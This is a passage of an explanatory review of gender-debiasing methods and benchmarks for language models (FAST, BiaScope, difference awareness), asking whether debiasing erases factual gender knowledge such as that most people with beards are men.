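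Sparing the factual coordinates helps. In ELECTRA, it preserves ten times as much of the measure for gendered nouns but leaves slightly more stereotyping. In BERT-large, it preserves more of the measure and also leaves less stereotyping.

But the method removes a good deal of factual gender information along with the bias, despite the paper's subtitle, "without losing factual gender information". After taking square roots to undo the squaring, we find that gendered nouns in BERT-base kept 69% of their typical effect on the pronoun and neutral nouns kept 54%. The figures for BERT-large were 46% and 32%. The method therefore preserves more of the facts than of the stereotypes, which ablation didn't manage. It also made the models somewhat worse at filling gaps in ordinary text, with BERT-base finding the right word 48.0% of the time, down from 52.6%.

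Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil returned to the problem in *Dual Debiasing* (2025), where they try to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender in translation as well. Eleven of Veloso and Schütze's prompt templates come from that paper.

The 2022 method's probe learns what counts as "factual" entirely from pronouns, which is a limitation for unpaired words. If the model links beards to men through a coordinate that matters for stereotypes but not much for pronouns, the method erases that link along with the stereotypes.

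### A place for "beard" in the prompts

GKnow's factual prompts use pronouns, 20 first names, words like "woman" and "male", and person nouns from Bartl and Leavy's list. None of them mentions a body part, a medical condition or a garment. Some of the classifications into facts and stereotypes are also disputable. GKnow lists "maid" as a stereotyped occupation, although Bolukbasi and colleagues had protected the word as gendered by definition, and counts "a feminine person" as a stereotyped description.

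Unpaired words would fit the template easily, as in "The person with a beard is nice, isn't", but it's hard to decide whether to score such a prompt as factual or stereotyped. Any probability for the opposite gender counts as an error in a factual prompt, while a strong preference for the expected gender counts as bias in a stereotyped one. Neither rule fits a person with a beard, for whom "he" should be much more probable than "she" but "she" isn't wrong.

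DiFair treats the beard sentence as factual, so a model gets the ideal score only if it assigns all the probability to the masculine word and none to the feminine word. That target is nearly right for "beard" but clearly too strict for breast cancer, which men can also get. People would agree even less on the right target for a prompt about a person in a bikini. To score such words properly, a dataset would need a target between the two extremes, based on how often the clue applies to each gender.

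## Tests of factual differences between groups

A tester can avoid setting a target for "beard" by asking about a fact instead of an association. "Most people with full beards are men" is true even though some women have beards. The test needs no female counterpart for "beard" because the tester compares "men" and "women" as answers in the same sentence. "Most people who wear bikinis are women" works the same way, and researchers can agree that it is true even if they disagree about whether "bikini" is a gendered word.

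### Building BiaScope

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, object that many debiasing methods treat social groups as interchangeable. A model that treats "mom" and "dad" alike in every sentence also considers them equally likely to give birth. Their benchmark, BiaScope, tests for this kind of damage. (An earlier version, BiasKE, appears in *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), with the same gender results for most methods.)

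Chen and colleagues collected biased statements about gender, race and religion from six existing datasets, including StereoSet. They then asked GPT-4 for common knowledge about the same groups. For a biased statement about moms, for example, GPT-4 produced the fact that moms generally give birth. Five annotators checked every fact for errors and bias.

The Retention Score (RS) is the percentage of these facts on which the debiased model gives the same answer as the original model. With $R$ for the set of facts, $G(k)$ for the original model's answer on fact $k$ and $G^*(k)$ for the debiased model's,

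$$\text{RS} = \frac{100}{|R|}\sum_{k\in R}\mathbb{1}\{G^*(k) = G(k)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

An untouched model scores 100 by definition, so RS alone would reward a method for doing nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore added the Paraphrase Stereotype Score (PS). GPT-4 reworded the biased statements, so that a mom who is more likely to "take care of" a child became one who is more likely to "raise" it. With $P$ for the set of reworded statements, $p^*(k)$ for the probability that the debiased model gives to the biased version and $p^*(k')$ for the unbiased one,

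$$\text{PS} = \frac{100}{|P|}\sum_{k\in P}\mathbb{1}\{p^*(k) > p^*(k')\}$$

The ideal score is 50, at which the model prefers the biased and unbiased versions equally often. The new wording also identifies methods that correct only the exact sentences they were trained on.

### Results on BERT

The table shows the gender results for BERT. The StereoSet column gives the percentage of items for which the model scores the stereotyped ending higher. The ideal is again 50.

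| Method | StereoSet | PS | RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.28 | 59.17 | 100.00 |
| CDA | 59.61 | 57.56 | 75.00 |
| Dropout | 60.68 | 58.65 | 87.50 |
| iterative nullspace projection | 56.66 | 54.15 | 66.67 |
| Auto-Debias | 59.65 | 57.64 | 58.33 |
| ROME | 60.02 | 58.12 | 97.22 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 51.84 | 51.75 | 54.17 |
| FAST | 51.16 | 50.80 | 95.83 |

ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a language model, shows why PS is necessary. It has the highest RS of any method but removes hardly any bias.

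Auto-Debias and CDA changed many factual answers without removing much of the stereotyping. Auto-Debias changed the answers to more than 40% of the facts and lowered PS by only 1.5 points. CDA changed a quarter of the answers and lowered PS by about the same amount. On GPT-2, which predicts the next word, CDA had an RS of 67.86 and made the StereoSet score slightly worse, from 62.65 to 64.02. The CDA results fit its lower DiFair scores on biological clues.

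### How FAST works

FAST (Fairness-Stamp), Chen and colleagues' own method, first looks for the layer that contributes most to biased predictions. It runs the model on a biased prompt and saves the output of every layer. It then changes the group in the prompt, for example from "mom" to "dad", and puts the saved output back one layer at a time. The layer that restores the most of the biased prediction is the one to correct, and in BERT this was the last layer. FAST adds a small network beside it and trains only that network, which has 1.6 million parameters next to BERT's 110 million. Training minimises

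$$L = L_e + 40\,L_{s1} + 0.1\,L_{s2}$$

Here $L_e$ is the gap in probability between a biased statement and its counterpart. The other two terms penalise changes to the model's predictions, $L_{s1}$ for the prompts in the training statements and $L_{s2}$ for simple prompts such as "Mom is". With $L_e$ alone, RS fell to 52.38.

FAST's low stereotype scores warrant some caution because its training statements come from StereoSet and the other datasets used to test it. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same statements and loss lowered the scores almost as far. But it also changed nearly half of the facts, so FAST's high RS probably comes from its design. The advantage shrinks in larger models. On Llama-2-7b, FAST had an RS of 78.57, only slightly above CDA's on BERT.

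FAST's users list the biased statements they want to correct, so a stereotype that isn't on the list may remain. Like OSCaR, FAST doesn't need a list of gendered words to protect.

### Agreement is not truth

RS counts how often the debiased model agrees with the original model, even when the original was wrong. If the original answers eight of ten factual questions correctly, the debiased model agrees with it fully only by repeating the two wrong answers as well.

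| What debiasing does | Same answers as before | RS | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| corrects both errors | 8 | 80 | 10 |
| adds two new errors | 8 | 80 | 6 |

The model that learned two facts gets the same score as the model that lost two, and the one that kept its errors gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the facts BERT got right before debiasing. If it got nearly all of them right, agreement with its original answers would be almost the same as accuracy. A tester could avoid the problem by reporting the share of correct answers before and after debiasing.

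RS also doesn't account for the model's confidence. If the probability of "mom" as the person who gives birth falls from 95% to 55%, the answer is still "mom" and the fact counts as retained. DiFair's gap score would show a large drop.

If each question is a choice between two words, such as "mom" and "dad", a model that guesses would agree with the original about half the time. Auto-Debias's score of 58.33 would then be close to chance, and "58% retained" would understate the damage.

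### How many facts, and which ones

Chen and colleagues collected about 8,200 biased gender items, counting both sentences and words, but they don't state the number of gender facts. The scores suggest that it is small. Every RS in the table is a whole number of facts out of 48, apart from ROME's, which fits an average over three training runs. CDA kept 36 answers, iterative nullspace projection 32, Auto-Debias 28 and FAST 46. (The results for GPT-2 fit 28 facts, and some of the additional BERT experiments fit 42.)

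With 48 facts, a score of 75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 61 to 85, if we treat the facts as a random sample. The published margins of error are much narrower because they include only the variation between training runs. FAST's ten-fact lead over CDA is hard to explain by chance, but CDA's four-fact lead over iterative nullspace projection could easily be due to chance.

The paper prints nine of the gender facts. Seven are about bodies: birth, sperm, testosterone, X chromosomes, male reproductive organs, muscle mass and breast development. The other two are that females tend to live longer and that a certain countess is someone's mom. None of the nine mentions a beard or clothing, though some of the facts it doesn't print may.

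A fact about beards would fit well because, like the one about muscle mass, it is true only in general. The annotators might have rejected a fact about bikinis, because Chen and colleagues told them to reject anything biased, and an annotator could reasonably see a stereotype in a sentence about what women wear.

### Tests that a model blind to gender can pass

BiaScope is unusual in penalising a model for treating groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, and their table shows that 30 of them favour a model that ignores group differences. The paper reports 32 of 37, but the 32 counts components, of which the table has 40 because three benchmarks have two each.

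They found no benchmark that tested knowledge of facts that differ between groups. (Their list doesn't include DiFair or BiasKE, which both contain such facts.)

Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to treat groups differently "difference awareness." Their examples include the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that ignores gender gets this wrong, even if it looks fair on other tests.

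### Facts, values and associations

They also divide fairness tests into three kinds, all of which can include questions about beards. Descriptive tests contain questions about the world as it is, and normative tests contain questions about what should happen according to values that the tester states. Correlation tests measure an association without specifying whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

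| Question | Kind | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are most people with full beards men? | descriptive | a count of people with beards |
| Should an advertisement for beard oil show only men? | normative | a value that the tester has to state |
| Should "beard" be closer to "man" than to "woman"? | correlation | nothing, until the tester chooses a standard |

By this division, direct bias, WEAT and DiFair's sentence about a bearded husband are all correlation tests, although Zakizadeh and colleagues classify the sentence's clue as a biological fact. The division also helps explain the disagreement over "bikini", which is about what a vector should represent rather than any fact about swimwear.

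A tester can make a correlation test clearer by choosing a standard, such as the actual share of men among people with beards. That works for "beard", but by the same standard the stereotype about "nurse" would be correct, since most nurses are women. If the standard is what would be true in a world without gender roles, "nurse" becomes neutral and "beard" stays male, but people would still disagree about "bikini".

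A descriptive test doesn't separate "beard" from "nurse" either. "Most nurses are women" is as true as "most people with full beards are men". A good model should know both facts, but debiasing should stop it from assuming that a particular nurse is a woman.

Wang and colleagues did not build correlation tests because they consider such tests too unclear for measuring difference awareness. They point out that linking women with shopping may seem harmful, but that a model needs this link to recognise the stereotype.

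### Measuring difference awareness

Their benchmark has four descriptive and four normative sets, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer names one of two groups. In the other half, the correct answer is that the groups don't differ or that they deserve the same treatment.

Let $A$ be the number of correct answers in the first half, $B$ the number that name the wrong group and $C$ the number that treat the groups as equal. Let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of answers in the second half that wrongly name the first or the second group. The two scores are

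$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also identifies differences where there are none. Three invented models show why both measures are necessary.

| Model | A | B | C | D + E | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
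| always answers "no difference" | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| always names a group | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| names a group when it seems relevant | 600 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

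They then tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One of the prompts was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could argue for asylum, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to refuse asylum to both groups. The prompts had a much larger effect on the normative questions, but they also made models give wrong answers to factual ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither gender was.

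Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences had the opposite drawback. They raised DiffAware on the normative questions, but CtxtAware generally fell.

The benchmark barely covers bodies. Its descriptive sets cover religion by country, occupations, US law and asylum, and Wang and colleagues list medical differences among the topics they left out. Some questions involve clothes, such as one about whether an employer must accommodate a hijab, but the relevant difference there is religious. The benchmark also has no separate score for gender.

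### Do models know more than they answer?

A debiasing prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. So if a model answers correctly without the prompt and wrongly with it, the prompt must have changed how the model uses the fact rather than erased it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, make a broader version of this argument. They argue that when a model has to work out at the same time whether a group difference matters and what follows from it, it falls back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. They call this "fairness heuristic substitution", after the psychological idea that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

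The test splits the task into two steps. The model first decides whether group membership is relevant to the question, answering only "liberty" (treat the groups the same) or "difference". It then answers the original question while able to see the label it chose. The labels come from the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice.

The evaluation covered ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative sets from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method showed the model a solved pair of questions from the same set.

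The table gives percentages averaged over the ten models. In the "asked again" column, the models answered a second time, in most cases after an instruction to avoid bias.

| Question set | DiffAware: asked once | asked again | two steps | All correct answers: asked once | two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful assumptions | 33.0 | 20.0 | 52.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| offensive phrases | 24.1 | 22.4 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 71.9 |
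| affirmative action | 56.8 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| cultural appropriation | 42.9 | 26.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 64.4 |

The two-step method considerably raises both DiffAware and the share of correct answers on the first two sets. This supports the idea that the models contained some knowledge that their answers hadn't reflected.

The affirmative action results are much weaker evidence. DiffAware rises by 28 points, but the share of correct answers stays at 55%. Eight of the ten models labeled more than 96% of these questions "difference", although that label was correct for only half. They mostly switched from treating everyone the same to always choosing that label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the shortcut moved to the first step.

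Another of their experiments raises doubts about why the method works. They replaced the model's own label with either the correct label or its opposite. On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the correct label led to better answers, as expected. The label made little difference on the other two sets, which are the ones where the method improved accuracy. Much of that gain must therefore come from something other than deciding correctly in the first step.

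They also searched seven of the models for neurons associated with each label. In six of them, when the model answered in one step, the "equal treatment" neurons were the more active group on over 70% of the affirmative action questions. Switching off 100 of these neurons in each layer lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on questions where equal treatment was correct, compared with 0.4 points for random neurons. This fits the idea that equal treatment is the default, though some wrong answers may have other causes.

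### When a wrong answer means lost knowledge

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out the descriptive questions because a model that fails them may not know the fact. Their results are therefore about values, and they don't show that a model which treats men and women as equally likely to have beards knows that men are more likely to. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about facts, because their prompts turned correct answers about occupations into wrong ones without changing the models.

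Methods such as CDA change the model's parameters, so they could erase a fact. But the 12 answers that CDA changed in BERT don't prove that it did. An original answer may have been wrong, or BERT may still encode the fact in a form that the test sentence doesn't bring out.

Testing the model in several ways would help distinguish these cases. Suppose a debiased model answers that men and women are equally likely to have a full beard. When it continues stories about a stranger, however, it writes "he" in 90% of the stories where the stranger has a beard and in 50% of the others. The model has then kept the association, despite its direct answer. If the beard makes no difference in the stories or in any other wording, it is more likely that the model has lost the knowledge.

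When a program processes patient records, a wrong answer about prostate cancer does the same harm whether the model has lost the relevant knowledge or still has it but fails to use it. But a better prompt may be enough to fix the problem if the model still has the knowledge, while a model that has lost it needs more training or another source for the fact.
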